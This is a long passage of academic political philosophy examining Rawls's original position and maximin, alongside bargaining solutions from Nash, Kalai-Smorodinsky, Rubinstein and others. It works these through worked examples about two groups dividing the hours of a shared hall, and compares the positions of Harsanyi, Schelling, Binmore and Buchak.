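Rawls connects his principles with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He says a person would follow this rule when designing a society in which his enemy would assign him his place. The parties don't believe they have such an enemy, and Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a poor rule. Suppose one option pays either nothing or $1,000, and another pays either a tenth of a cent or $1. Maximin selects the second option, giving up a chance of $1,000 to guarantee a tenth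 of a cent.

He therefore has to show that the original position is unusual. He argues that maximin makes sense when the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that the rule secures, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. The parties know too little about their society to estimate their chances of ending up in any position in it. The economist John Harsanyi would have them treat every position as equally likely, but Rawls thinks that a probability must be based on some evidence, especially when the chooser must justify the decision to his descendants.

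Rawls illustrates the rest of the argument most clearly with religious freedom. A party may turn out to belong to a minority faith, and under the principle of utility the satisfaction of the majority might justify restricting that faith's practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls thinks that someone who would risk religious freedom for a chance of greater benefits doesn't know what it means to have sincere convictions. The argument doesn't require the parties to be timid, since even people who enjoy gambling insure their homes, and they would have few chances to gamble in a strict religious society.

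Maximin gives much less support to the difference principle. In the tax example, a person who could live with an income of 20 could probably live with 18. The rule with a guaranteed minimum therefore has no intolerable outcome, and the case for using maximin fails without one. Rawls later acknowledged that maximin alone cannot justify the difference principle. In a preface dated 1990, he wrote that he should have made two comparisons. In the first, the parties would compare his two principles with average utility alone. In the second, they would compare his two principles with a mixed view that keeps the liberties and fair opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility. He thought the case for the difference principle was unlikely ever to be as strong as the case for the liberties.

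The parties also don't know how rich their society is, so they can't be sure that the highest possible minimum income will be satisfactory. If it isn't, they have good reason to care about gains above it.

### The strains of commitment

Someone who makes an agreement in good faith has to believe that he can keep it even if things go badly for him, whereas a gambler can plan to back out if he loses. People can therefore agree to fewer things than they could rationally choose. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping an agreement that turns out badly the "strains of commitment", and he expects the parties to use their general knowledge of psychology to work out which principles would involve the most strain.

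Under the principle of utility, some people might have to accept worse prospects for their whole lives because others gain more. Rawls doubts that anyone could sincerely promise to do so. Under his own principles, even the worst-off keep their liberties and know that inequalities work in their favour. He admits that his principles would be hard on people who benefit from unjust institutions, but says they could not have kept their position anyway. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that they would find it easy to keep a promise to follow his principles.

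Publicity makes the strain worse, because people at the bottom of a utilitarian society know they have less so that others can have more. Rawls expects them to lose self-respect and to support the system less willingly. A utilitarian can answer that a loss of self-respect lowers utility, so the principle already takes it into account. Rawls replies that the parties are choosing a principle for people to follow publicly. If average utility would be higher in a society that publicly followed his two principles, the parties would have a reason to choose them, and it would be a mistake to call the result utilitarian.

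These arguments are persuasive about losing one's freedom but weaker about living on 18 instead of 20. Rawls conjectured that the less advantaged would grow resentful even in a welfare state with a guaranteed minimum, and would withdraw from public life because they knew that policy often neglected them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the poorest citizens' low participation in politics, which fits the conjecture but could have many other causes.

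### The later argument from reciprocity

In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls defended the difference principle without relying on maximin. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) reconstructs the argument. Free and equal citizens start from an equal division and imagine lowering the tax on higher earnings step by step. At first, both the more and the less advantaged gain. Once the less advantaged reach their highest possible income, at the high tax in the example, the more advantaged can gain further only if the less advantaged lose. By agreeing to stop there, the more advantaged show that they don't want to profit at the others' expense.

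Otsuka accepts equality as a benchmark but sees no reason to move away from it in small steps. We can just as well compare the equal division directly with the moderate tax, under which the two groups gain 8 and 30. If we then move from the moderate tax to the high tax, the less advantaged gain 2 more and the others lose 10, so this move too benefits one group at the other's expense. Both taxes are better than equality for everyone, so mutual benefit alone can't decide between them. Rawls seems to need the further premise that a complaint from the worse-off group counts for more. Otsuka thinks a justification can come from a different account of reciprocity, one that considers how much better or worse off particular people could have been.

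Reciprocity is also a moral ideal, and moral ideals do not motivate the parties in the original position. It can affect their choice only indirectly, through their interest in self-respect and in living under institutions that people will willingly support. Someone who finds the ideal attractive could accept the difference principle without believing that self-interested parties would choose it.

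### The hall behind the veil

The choice of measure makes a large difference when we apply maximin to the shared hall. Suppose the chooser knows both groups' utilities but not which group is his. (Rawls's own veil would hide more.) If he applies maximin to utility, he makes the smaller of 2*x* and √(1 − *x*) as large as possible. A's utility rises with *x* and B's falls, so the best point is where they are equal:

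2*x* = √(1 − *x*), so 4*x*² + *x* − 1 = 0 and *x* = (√17 − 1)/8 ≈ 0.390

A gets 39 per cent of the hours, and each group has a utility of about 0.78. If the chooser applies maximin to hours instead, he makes the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x* as large as possible, which gives *x* = 0.5.

The utility result assumes that one unit of A's utility is worth the same as one unit of B's. Writing A's utility as *x*/5 describes the same preferences, but the two utilities are then equal when *x*/5 = √(1 − *x*), which gives A about 96 per cent of the hours. Maximin over utility therefore has no definite answer without an interpersonal comparison, whereas Gauthier's rule gave A 62 per cent on either scale. Counting hours avoids the problem and is closer to Rawls's practice of counting primary goods, but it ignores that B's first few hours matter much more to B than its last few.

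Maximin over hours leads to an even split only because the number of hours is fixed. Suppose the hall normally opens for 40 hours a week, but can open for 55 if A acts as caretaker in return for extra time. If A gets 30 hours and B gets 25, B is better off than with the 20 hours it would get from an even split of 40, so the difference principle applied to hours would favour the unequal rule. A's barn changes none of these results, because nobody behind the veil can threaten to use it.

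The hall example illustrates the arithmetic, but Rawls did not intend his principles for cases like it. He says that they may not work for private associations and do not cover the division of goods among people one knows. He also warns that our intuitions about such divisions may be a poor guide to the design of a society. A common objection is that the difference principle seems to forbid a gain of a billion dollars for the better-off if the worst-off would lose a penny. Rawls replies that real institutions don't present such choices, because equal liberties, open careers and a competitive economy link the prospects of different groups. He accepts that his defence of the principle therefore depends partly on economics.

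### Adjusting the original position

Rawls thought that for each traditional theory of justice there was probably some version of the initial situation in which the parties would choose it, so he has to defend his own version. Each of its conditions should seem reasonable by itself, such as the condition that nobody can tailor principles to his own case. The resulting principles should also fit the judgments we are most confident about, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Where they don't fit, we can change the conditions or revise the judgments, going back and forth until the principles and judgments match. Rawls calls this state reflective equilibrium. For example, he changed the parties' motives when his original description let them leave nothing to later generations.

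Rawls acknowledges that he designs the choice "so that we get the desired solution." If we use our conclusions to select the conditions, the parties' agreement can't be independent evidence for those conclusions. But Rawls never claims to derive justice from self-evident premises. He thinks a theory is justified by many considerations that support one another. The method can still help with questions we are unsure about. A person who is sure that racial discrimination is unjust, but unsure how to distribute wealth, can ask which conditions explain his judgment about discrimination and then see what they imply about wealth.

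Munoz-Dardé argues that Rawls intended the original position to set out reasons people already care about when they think about justice, not to discover principles. Rawls had once described the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice, but in 2001 he called that description "simply a mistake." Scanlon concluded that we could do without the original position and ask directly which principles people could justify to one another. Munoz-Dardé would keep it, because people who live in an unjust society find some of its injustices natural, and the veil of ignorance helps them see their institutions from outside. This works only if they remember to hide the right facts. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls lists class, talents and temperament among the facts the parties do not know about themselves, but he does not mention sex, which Munoz-Dardé's summary includes.

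## Does rational bargaining lead to one answer?

Gauthier's rule gives group A 62 per cent of the hours in the shared hall, and Nash's gives it two-thirds. Both men assume that the groups are rational, know all the facts and are free to refuse a deal, so the difference must come from another assumption. Contractarians need to identify it because, if rational people could reach many different agreements, something other than rationality has to select one. That may be a moral premise or a local custom.

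### Nash's four conditions

Nash listed conditions that the solution to any bargain should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. The first condition is Pareto optimality, which rules out wasted hours.

The second is symmetry, the condition that parties in identical bargaining situations receive identical gains. If A and B valued hours in the same way and had the same fallback, giving 60 per cent to the group founded first would violate symmetry.

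The third condition is invariance, which requires the agreement to stay the same when we write a party's utility on a different scale. This rules out some attractive principles, such as choosing the division with the largest total utility. If we write A's utility as 2*x*, the total 2*x* + √(1 − *x*) is largest at *x* = 15/16. If we write A's utility as *x*/5, the total is largest when A gets no hours.

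| Rule | A's share if its utility is 2*x* | A's share if its utility is *x*/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total utility | 94% | 0% |
| Equal utilities | 39% | 96% |
| Gauthier's rule | 62% | 62% |
| Nash solution | 67% | 67% |

The fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that parties who would choose an agreement from a large set of options should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. If the groups would have given A two-thirds of the hours in the hall, a fire regulation that limits A to 70 per cent should not change their agreement. Nash argued that two people who regard a bargain as fair should be willing to promise not to pursue certain others. Such a promise reduces the larger set to the smaller one.

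The only rule that satisfies all four conditions is the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over the fallback point. In the hall, that means maximising 2*x*√(1 − *x*), and the 2 makes no difference to where the maximum lies. Setting the derivative of *x*√(1 − *x*) to zero gives

√(1 − *x*) = *x* / (2√(1 − *x*)), so 2(1 − *x*) = *x* and *x* = 2/3

The hall can also illustrate Nash's proof. At *x* = 2/3, A's utility is 4/3 and B's is 1/√3. If we divide A's utility by 4/3 and B's by 1/√3, each group gets 1. On these new scales, no division of the hall gives the groups a total of more than 2. (If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that division and the Nash division otherwise would give utilities whose product is above 1, but the largest possible product is 1.) In a bigger problem, the groups could reach any pair of non-negative utilities that add up to 2 or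 less. The groups' positions in this problem are identical, so symmetry and Pareto optimality together imply that each gets 1. The hall problem has fewer options but includes this one, so by independence the groups choose it there too. By invariance, changing the scales back doesn't affect the choice.

Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, points out a further condition, usually unstated, that the solution must depend only on the available utilities and the fallback point. A rule that divides the hours equally satisfies invariance because it ignores utility, but it violates this condition because it uses information about hours, which Nash's theory leaves out.

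### Replacing independence with monotonicity

Independence is the most disputed of the four conditions. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with monotonicity, kept the other three, and proved that these conditions also lead to a unique solution for two parties. Suppose each party's best possible result stays the same, but for every utility one party might demand, more is now left for the other. Monotonicity requires that the other party not end up with less.

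The Nash solution can violate this condition. Suppose two groups can choose one of three timetables or draw lots between them. One is worth 1 to the first group and nothing to the second, another is worth nothing to the first and 1 to the second, and a compromise is worth 0.75 to each. The Nash solution is the compromise. If a timetable worth 1 to the first group and 0.7 to the second replaces the compromise, the second group's prospects seem better. For example, if the first group insists on 0.75, the second can now get 0.775 from a lottery with a three-in-four chance of the new timetable and a one-in-four chance of the second group's favourite. But the Nash solution selects the new timetable, so the second group falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution here gives each group about 0.77.

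Their solution gives both parties the same proportion, as large as possible, of the most each could get without pushing the other below its fallback. In the hall, the two proportions are equal when *x* = √(1 − *x*), the same condition that gives Gauthier's 62 per cent. For two parties, his rule and theirs always give the same result.

The fire regulation shows a drawback of the rule. If A can use at most 70 per cent of the hours, its highest possible utility falls from 2 to 1.4. The condition for equal proportions becomes *x*/0.7 = √(1 − *x*), and A's share drops from 62 to about 50 per cent. A therefore loses about an eighth of the hall's hours because of a limit higher than the share it would have received anyway. Some people will find that absurd, while others will think A had a weaker claim once it could no longer hope for the whole hall. Neither intuition seems to be about rationality,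 and each makes one of the two conditions look obvious.

With more than two parties, equal proportions can be wasteful, as they would be for the group that only wants to store chairs in the cellar. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, modified the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for larger groups. His rule first makes the smallest proportional gain as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Imai used a modified independence condition as well as monotonicity, and noted that his result can be adapted to derive a Rawlsian rule that gives priority to the worst-off. Gauthier and Rawls use similar mathematics to protect whoever does worst, but they measure how well each party does in different ways.

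### Patience as bargaining power

Conditions like these describe the agreement but not how the parties reach it. Nash also modelled a procedure in which each party pursues its own interest. Suppose A and B each write down a demand for hours in the hall without seeing the other's. If there are enough hours for both, each gets what it demanded, and otherwise neither gets any. If B demands 10 per cent, A's best demand is 90, and B's best response to 90 is 10. The same is true of any other pair of demands that add up to 100. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, calls this the most natural way to model bargaining, but it has a continuum of equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no party gains by departing alone.

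Nash narrowed these down by assuming that the groups are slightly unsure how much is available. Each group must then weigh a larger demand against a greater risk of a clash. A small increase in A's share raises its utility by a proportion equal to 1/*x* times the increase. For B the multiplier is 1/(2(1 − *x*)), because its utility is a square root. The extra risk is the same for both, so both will keep their demands only when the two proportions are equal, which again happens at *x* = 2/3.

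The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a more familiar procedure in 1982. A makes an offer, B either accepts it or makes a counter-offer, and they alternate until someone accepts. An agreement is worth less the later it comes, because each round of delay multiplies its utility by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Rubinstein also excluded empty threats by requiring each party's plan to be rational at every stage, including stages the parties never reach.

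When A makes an offer, it gives B just enough to stop B from waiting to make its own, and B treats A in the same way. Let *x* be A's share when A makes the offer and *y* its share when B does. Then

√(1 − *x*) = δ√(1 − *y*) and 2*y* = δ × 2*x*

The second equation gives *y* = δ*x*. Putting that into the first and squaring gives 1 − *x* = δ²(1 − δ*x*), so

*x* = (1 + δ) / (1 + δ + δ²)

If δ is 0.9, A gets 70 per cent of the hours when it goes first and 63 per cent when B does. As the time between offers shrinks, δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears, and both figures approach two-thirds. This is the same split that Nash's solution gives, although Rubinstein's model does not assume Nash's conditions.

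The parties reach the ordinary Nash solution only if they are equally patient. If the value of an agreement falls twice as fast with delay for A as for B, A's share approaches a half. If it falls twice as fast for B as for A, A's share approaches four-fifths. As Binmore explains, the general result is a weighted Nash solution, which raises each party's gain to a power before multiplying the gains together. The power represents bargaining strength, which here depends on how patient the party is. It doesn't depend on skill, since both parties already play as well as possible.

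Small changes to the procedure can alter these results. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both parties visibly commit themselves to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. When the parties value shares alike and δ is 0.9, the party who goes first gets 53 per cent in Rubinstein's game but 47 per cent in theirs. That difference also vanishes as δ approaches 1. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, made a more damaging change by letting the parties' choices during a dispute affect what each receives while it lasts, as when A and B can disturb each other's temporary rehearsals. The game can then have several equilibria.

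### Binmore's case against Gauthier

Gauthier asked whether there are principles of rational bargaining that apply as universally as the principle of maximising expected utility. Binmore thinks there are none. In his view, the problem has no definite answer until we know what the bargainers can do and when, and ordinary utility maximisation should then be enough to find one. On this view, Nash's conditions are predictions about how rational people will behave under certain procedures. Independence is a reasonable prediction for the demand game, because removing options that neither group was going to use gives neither a reason to change its demand.

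Binmore accepts that some procedures lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. In one, designed by the economist Hervé Moulin, each party bids a probability, and the higher bidder proposes a deal. If the other party accepts, a referee runs a lottery that gives them the deal with the probability the higher bidder named, and nothing otherwise. Binmore asks where the referee came from and why the parties obey the rules. Rubinstein's bargainers need no referee and have no obvious reason to cheat. Binmore also rejects the argument that a party with better options has a stronger bargaining position and so should get more, because this is sometimes false in the procedures he considers natural.

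In Gauthier's own procedure, the parties first make claims and then make concessions. Binmore can't see what the claims stage is for, since each group already knows that the other could claim the whole hall. He also finds a gap in the argument that rational people will concede equally. The argument relies on the plausible premise that no rational person expects another to do what she would refuse to do in identical circumstances, but A and B are in different circumstances. Gauthier treats their concessions as equivalent because his formula gives 38 per cent for both, even though A gives up 38 per cent of the hours and B gives up 62.

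Binmore's theory seems clearly better than Gauthier's as an account of what self-interested bargainers would do. It also shows how much the outcome depends on the details of the bargaining. For example, if A can use its barn only by walking away from the talks, the barn doesn't raise A's share, because two-thirds of the hall is already worth more to A than the barn. Gauthier accepted the Nash solution for a time in the 1990s, but his 2013 revision again used proportional gains.

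But Binmore uses the Nash solution only to predict what people would agree to, including people in his own version of the original position. He agrees that it has no merit as a standard of fairness. He thinks ethical judgments require interpersonal comparisons, which the solution excludes. A contractarian who wants to justify the division to B would have to explain why B should get less because A finds it easier to wait. It is also hard to say how patient the parties to a hypothetical agreement are, since no time passes while they make it.

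### Schelling's objection

In 1881 the economist F. Y. Edgeworth complained that almost every kind of social and political contract was indeterminate. Thomas Schelling argued in a 1956 essay that this is true of bargaining in general. *Mysterious Bargaining* (Usher, 2008) summarizes Schelling's central idea as the claim that rational self-interest does not determine which of many mutually beneficial bargains people will strike, especially when they can bind themselves. Suppose A signs a contract to pay a large penalty to a third party if it ever accepts less than 90 per cent of the hours. B can now have 10 per cent or nothing, and rationally takes the 10 per cent. But B could have signed such a contract first. If both sign at once, they reach no agreement and the hall stays locked.

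Binmore replies that a commitment needs something to enforce it, so announcing one isn't enough to make one. If theorists assume a commitment, they must explain where it came from. This is a good objection to assuming that anyone can commit to anything, but real negotiators often have the means to commit themselves. They answer to boards that have already voted, or they need a reputation that they would lose by backing down.

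John Harsanyi defended determinacy in a different way. *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, a history of his debate with Schelling, recounts how in 1956 he derived Nash's solution from an older model by Frederik Zeuthen. Suppose A demands 90 per cent of the hours and B offers it 60. A would get a utility of 1.8 from its own demand and 1.2 from B's offer, so insisting is worthwhile only if the risk of deadlock is below one in three. B would get 0.63 from its own offer and 0.32 from A's demand, so it can tolerate a risk of up to one in two. In Zeuthen's model, the party who can tolerate less risk, here A, makes the next concession, and the concessions lead step by step to the Nash solution.

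A can calculate the highest risk of conflict worth accepting, but this doesn't establish how likely B is to hold out. If A is confident that B will give in, it is rational for A to hold out even if A has the lower limit. Harsanyi therefore had to add the assumption that both parties expect the one with the lower limit to yield. Schelling denied that rationality alone could justify such an expectation.

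According to Schelling, the parties need an outcome that each expects the other to expect. It may stand out, or custom may have made it familiar. A and B would probably think of an even split of the hours, or of one group having weekdays and the other weekends, but they are unlikely to think of 61.8 per cent. Usher similarly finds that most later theories reach a definite answer either by assuming a shared sense of fairness or by imposing a procedure. He thinks we have reason to expect people to strike bargains because they usually do, though no theorem guarantees that they will.

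### Does rationality require symmetry?

Gauthier and Nash both rely on symmetry, and without it Nash's theorem rules out very little. Binmore cites a proof that the remaining conditions allow every weighted Nash solution. If A's weight is *w* and B's is 1 − *w*, A's share of the hall's hours is 2*w*/(1 + *w*). A gets two-thirds when *w* is 1/2, as in the ordinary Nash solution, half when *w* is 1/3, and about 95 per cent when *w* is 9/10. Any division that gives both groups some time is the solution for some pair of weights.

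Nash first explained symmetry as equality of bargaining skill. Some philosophers argue that equally rational people in the same situation need not do equally well. Suppose two groups value hours in exactly the same way, but both expect a 60–40 division in favour of the first. The first group is then rational to demand 60 and the second to demand 40. Two people who reach a narrow door together will also get stuck if they both reason their way to the same choice, because one of them needs to go first. On this view, symmetry is a substantive constraint on the agreement, so a contractarian who uses it to get a unique answer has given up the aim of deriving justice from rationality alone.

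Rubinstein and Rasmusen don't require the agreement itself to be symmetric, but they build symmetry into the rules of bargaining. Rubinstein gives his bargainers equal turns to make offers, and they end up close to an even split when they have the same preferences and are equally patient. If a lottery decided who made each offer, and the first group had three chances in four of winning it, that group would get close to 75 per cent. In Rasmusen's model, each party chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises the risk that talks collapse. The party with the larger share has more to lose, so it has less reason to be tough. The result is an even split, but the model assumes that the same toughness brings the same share whoever chooses it.

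Contractarians can try to derive symmetry without specifying a bargaining procedure. They can start from their original question of what rational people would agree to if they were free to deliberate about how to organise society. Such people would have no deadline and would lose nothing by talking longer. Each would therefore accept an offer only if she believed that the other would never agree to anything better for her. So when two people agree, each must believe this about the other.

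Now suppose that their situations are identical and they are about to settle on 60 for him and 40 for her. To accept this, she must believe that he will never take less than 60, while he can be persuaded that she will take 40. She needs a reason to think he is more stubborn than she is, but their preferences, options and powers of reasoning are the same, so they provide none. He can't wear her down by waiting, and neither of them has made a binding commitment. She therefore has no reason to stop at 40 and loses nothing by continuing to bargain. The argument leads to an even split without assuming a duty to be fair, because an even split is the only division they can both accept without believing in a difference that doesn't exist.

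This argument answers part of the objection. A 60–40 agreement between identical parties does need an explanation, and the argument rules out the most obvious ones. But it doesn't explain how people come to agree on what is feasible, only what they must believe once they have agreed. Two people could go on talking for ever. The argument also doesn't deal with custom. If everyone in town expects the older group to get 60 per cent, the younger group has an excellent reason to believe that the older one won't accept less. The contractarian has to exclude such expectations. He can say that he is trying to justify social arrangements from scratch and so can't take existing ones for granted, which is a methodological reason, not a moral premise. Even so, he has hidden some facts from the parties, and people who live with those expectations may ask why the agreement concerns them.

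Symmetry also applies directly only to people in identical situations, and A and B are in different ones. Someone who accepts the whole argument still has to choose between independence and monotonicity before dividing the hall.

The difficulty remains even if a theory covers only the most urgent conflicts. The philosopher Michael Moehler proposes that people with no shared morality should first secure everyone's minimum standard of living, if the disputed goods allow it, and then divide the rest by relative bargaining power, as in a Nash bargain. He argues that this is the only rational rule for people who want to avoid violence. In *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, Messina and Wiens (2020) rebuild his argument as a repeated game and conclude that it works only with assumptions that go beyond the standard theory of rationality. One assumption concerns the options, since Moehler's parties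 seem to consider only three rules: his own and two that give everything to one side. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and fighting would destroy 20 and leave each with 40. If the options also included a 55–45 rule, neither party would gain by abandoning it while the other complied.

A theorist can also add a moral premise openly. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* applies a rule that combines Kantian and utilitarian ideas to the Nash bargaining game, partly to deal with its many competing solutions. The rule may produce a single answer, but only for people who accept it.

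### When conventions decide

If rationality leaves several agreements open, people may still settle on one by learning what others do. Suppose a region has many halls, each shared by a group like A and a group like B, and the groups know two customs, an even split and a split that gives the A-type group two-thirds. An A-type group always gets a utility of 1 by demanding half. If it demands two-thirds, it gets 1.33 from a partner who asks for a third and nothing from one who asks for half. It should therefore demand two-thirds only if more than 75 per cent of B-type groups ask for a third. By similar arithmetic, a B-type group should demand half only if more than about 82 per cent of A-type groups do.

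Once most groups follow either custom, no group gains by breaking it alone. But the even split is easier to upset. It begins to break down when about 18 per cent of A-type groups demand two-thirds, because B-type groups then do better by asking for a third. The other custom lasts until 25 per cent of B-type groups hold out for half. If groups occasionally experiment or make mistakes, over a long period they will probably spend more time dividing their halls by the two-thirds split that Nash predicted, even though they didn't reason as he did.

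The result depends on what people can learn. Bruner (2018), in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, notes that earlier work on how social contracts evolve used simple norms in rigid settings. He models norms that apply to a wide range of bargains, and finds that the utilitarian solution, which maximises total utility, has a privileged status because it is stable. In the hall example, this solution would give A 94 per cent of the hours if we treated the original utility scales as comparable. So even theorists who let learning determine the outcome have not found a single solution.

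If conventions decide the outcome, a contractarian can still say that rationality rules out some conventions. Rational people can reject a custom that wastes hours, and they have no reason to comply with one that leaves them worse off than their fallback. Within those limits, each party has a reason to follow the custom that the others follow. Binmore sees morality in much this way, as a system of rules for selecting and sustaining equilibria. But a custom that favours whichever group was founded first can be as stable as one that ignores founding dates. Someone who objects to the first custom has to argue that it is unfair, because she can't show that its followers are irrational.

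Conventions also fail when the two sides follow different ones. If A comes from a town that uses the Nash solution and B from one that uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A asks for 66.7 per cent of the hours and B for 38.2. That adds up to almost 105 per cent, so the hall stays locked. If A instead uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B the Nash solution, A asks for 61.8 per cent and B for 33.3, and nearly 5 per cent of the hours go unused. The two groups could agree to split the difference between the solutions, but only if each expects the other to accept that way of settling such disputes.

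## Does choice behind a veil lead to one answer?

Behind a veil of ignorance, one chooser can replace the groups who bargain over the hall, but he still has to decide how to deal with not knowing who he will be. Theorists disagree about what he would choose, even when they set aside disagreements about values, which can remain behind the veil. Some conclude that he would choose average utilitarianism, others the difference principle, a compromise between the two, or a form of egalitarianism.

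### An equal chance of being anyone

John Harsanyi used a device like the original position in two papers of the 1950s, a few years before Rawls did. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975) restates his version in a review of Rawls's book. A man who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it, and would be a minor official under socialism, expresses a personal preference, but he makes a moral judgment if he compares the two systems as though he were equally likely to take anyone's place in either.

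Suppose a society has *n* people with utilities *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>n</sub>. Someone with a 1/*n* chance of being each of them has an expected utility of

(1/*n*)*u*<sub>1</sub> + (1/*n*)*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + (1/*n*)*u*<sub>n</sub>

This is the society's average utility. If he maximises his expected utility, as he should under the standard theory of rational choice, he will always choose the arrangement with the highest average.

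In the shared hall, a chooser with an equal chance of being A or B maximises the groups' average utility, so he picks the division with the largest total, *x* = 0.9375. A gets a utility of 1.875, while B gets about 6 per cent of the hours and a utility of 0.25. The average is 1.06, compared with 0.85 for an even split.

Harsanyi defends the assumption of an equal chance of being anyone in two ways. The first is the principle of indifference, by which possibilities are treated as equally likely when there is no evidence favouring one over another. The second is the moral argument that equal chances give everyone's interests the same weight. The moral argument is harder for Rawls to dismiss because it doesn't treat the chances as a guess that needs evidence. But if equal weight means counting each unit of utility equally, whoever gets it, then the premise already contains much of utilitarianism.

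The argument also requires interpersonal comparisons of utility, because the division with the highest average depends on the scale we use for each group's utility. Harsanyi asks the chooser to imagine having another person's tastes as well as his circumstances, since we should judge a fish-heavy diet for students by whether they like fish, not by whether we do. He thinks these comparisons have a definite meaning because the same psychological laws govern everyone, so anyone with another person's biology and life history would have that person's preferences. That is plausible, but it doesn't obviously supply a common unit, because the scale of a person's utility is just as arbitrary for someone else who comes to share their preferences.

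Rawls objected that utilities derived from gambles measure people's attitudes to risk, which have no moral importance. Harsanyi replies that they measure how much things matter to people. A man may pay $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000 because he badly needs a large sum and would hardly miss a small one. B's caution might likewise reflect how much its first few hours matter. But another group could have the same utilities simply because it hates to gamble, so we couldn't tell from the utilities alone why a group was cautious.

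### The dispute about maximin

Harsanyi thought it irrational to use maximin in the original position. In his example, a New Yorker is offered a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which he can take only if he flies there the next day. Following maximin, he would have to stay in New York because the plane might crash, however unlikely that is. Harsanyi adds that a person who always followed the rule could never cross a street.

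Rawls agreed that the maximin rule is usually a poor guide to choices under uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls this rule and the maximin criterion for a fair distribution "two very different things", and gives reasons for the criterion that do not depend on the rule. The Chicago example therefore does not refute the difference principle.

Another of Harsanyi's examples targets the difference principle directly. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi says that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the other patient would benefit far more. Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's main institutions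 and not for a doctor's treatment of his patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense." A health service faces the same problem on a large scale when it has to decide whether to give priority to hundreds of thousands of patients who could recover or to those who are most hopelessly ill.

Rawls can reply that the least advantaged are the people with the fewest primary goods, and that health isn't among the primary goods he lists. The difference principle then doesn't require a health service to put dying patients first. But this reply avoids the problem only by leaving out health, which the parties would surely care about.

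Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about probabilities. Rawls would not let the parties use any that lacked a basis in evidence, but Harsanyi thought nobody could avoid using them. Suppose you must choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if she loses. If you take the first, you act as though her chance of winning were at least one half, and if you take the second, at most one half. In Harsanyi's view, someone who follows maximin likewise acts as though the worst outcome were certain or nearly so, and no evidence supports that probability either.

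Rawls argued that a cautious choice would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi replies that most of them could complain about it. For example, some might be denied a life-saving drug because an ancestor gave priority to the worst-off. But the worst-off descendant also has a complaint under average utility, so we first need to know whose complaint is stronger.

Harsanyi expected the two theories to agree in most practical cases, and he thought economists could use maximin as an approximation when studying income tax. But the theories differ sharply about liberty. He suggested that a poor country might have to curtail some civil liberties for its economy to grow, and he saw no reason to forbid this no matter how large the gain. Rawls's first principle normally forbids such an exchange.

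### Between the average and the minimum

Even if Rawls is right to exclude probabilities, the parties don't have to use maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four criteria for choosing without them. Laplace's treats all possibilities as equally likely, which leads to Harsanyi's answer, and Wald's is maximin. Hurwicz's ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst outcomes, with a weight that depends on how pessimistic the chooser is. Savage's minimises the largest regret, the gap between what a person gets and the most he could have got in the same position. In the hall, the chooser's regret is 2 − 2*x* if he turns out to be A and 1 − √(1 − *x*) if he turns out to be B. These are equal at *x* = 0.75, so A gets three-quarters of the hours. Gauthier's rule does the same calculation with each regret as a fraction of the largest possible regret in that position.

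We can also get different principles by giving the parties different vetoes. *On Measuring Welfare 'Behind a Veil of Ignorance'* considers how people behind a veil might rank income distributions. The result is maximin if each person can veto the acceptance of a distribution, but if each can veto its rejection, the best distribution is the one with the highest geometric mean. Maximising the geometric mean of the groups' utilities in the hall gives A two-thirds of the hours, as Nash's solution does, because the geometric mean is the square root of the product that Nash maximised.

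Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, accepts Harsanyi's equal chances but not his way of dealing with risk. Her parties start with the worst outcome, which they are sure to get at least, and add the possible gains above it. They multiply each gain by a function *r* of the chance of getting it. Someone who maximises expected utility uses *r*(*p*) = *p*. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², so a gain with a one-in-two chance counts for only a quarter of its size. For two equally likely positions, the value of an arrangement is then

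worse + ¼ × (better − worse) = 0.75 × worse + 0.25 × better

In the hall, this is highest at *x* = 0.4375, where A's utility is 0.875 and B's is 0.75. A is better off there, so the chooser maximises 0.25 × 2*x* + 0.75 × √(1 − *x*). The derivative is zero when √(1 − *x*) = 0.75, or 1 − *x* = 0.5625.

On Buchak's view, which she calls relative prioritarianism, everyone's interests count, but those of relatively worse-off people count for more. The earlier tax example shows how her view differs from Harsanyi's and from maximin, if we again treat income as a measure of utility. The weighted value is 10 with equal incomes, 22.5 with the high tax, 23.5 with the moderate tax and 21.5 with the low tax, so Buchak's chooser would pick the moderate tax. Harsanyi's chooser would pick the low tax, and a chooser who follows maximin would pick the high tax.

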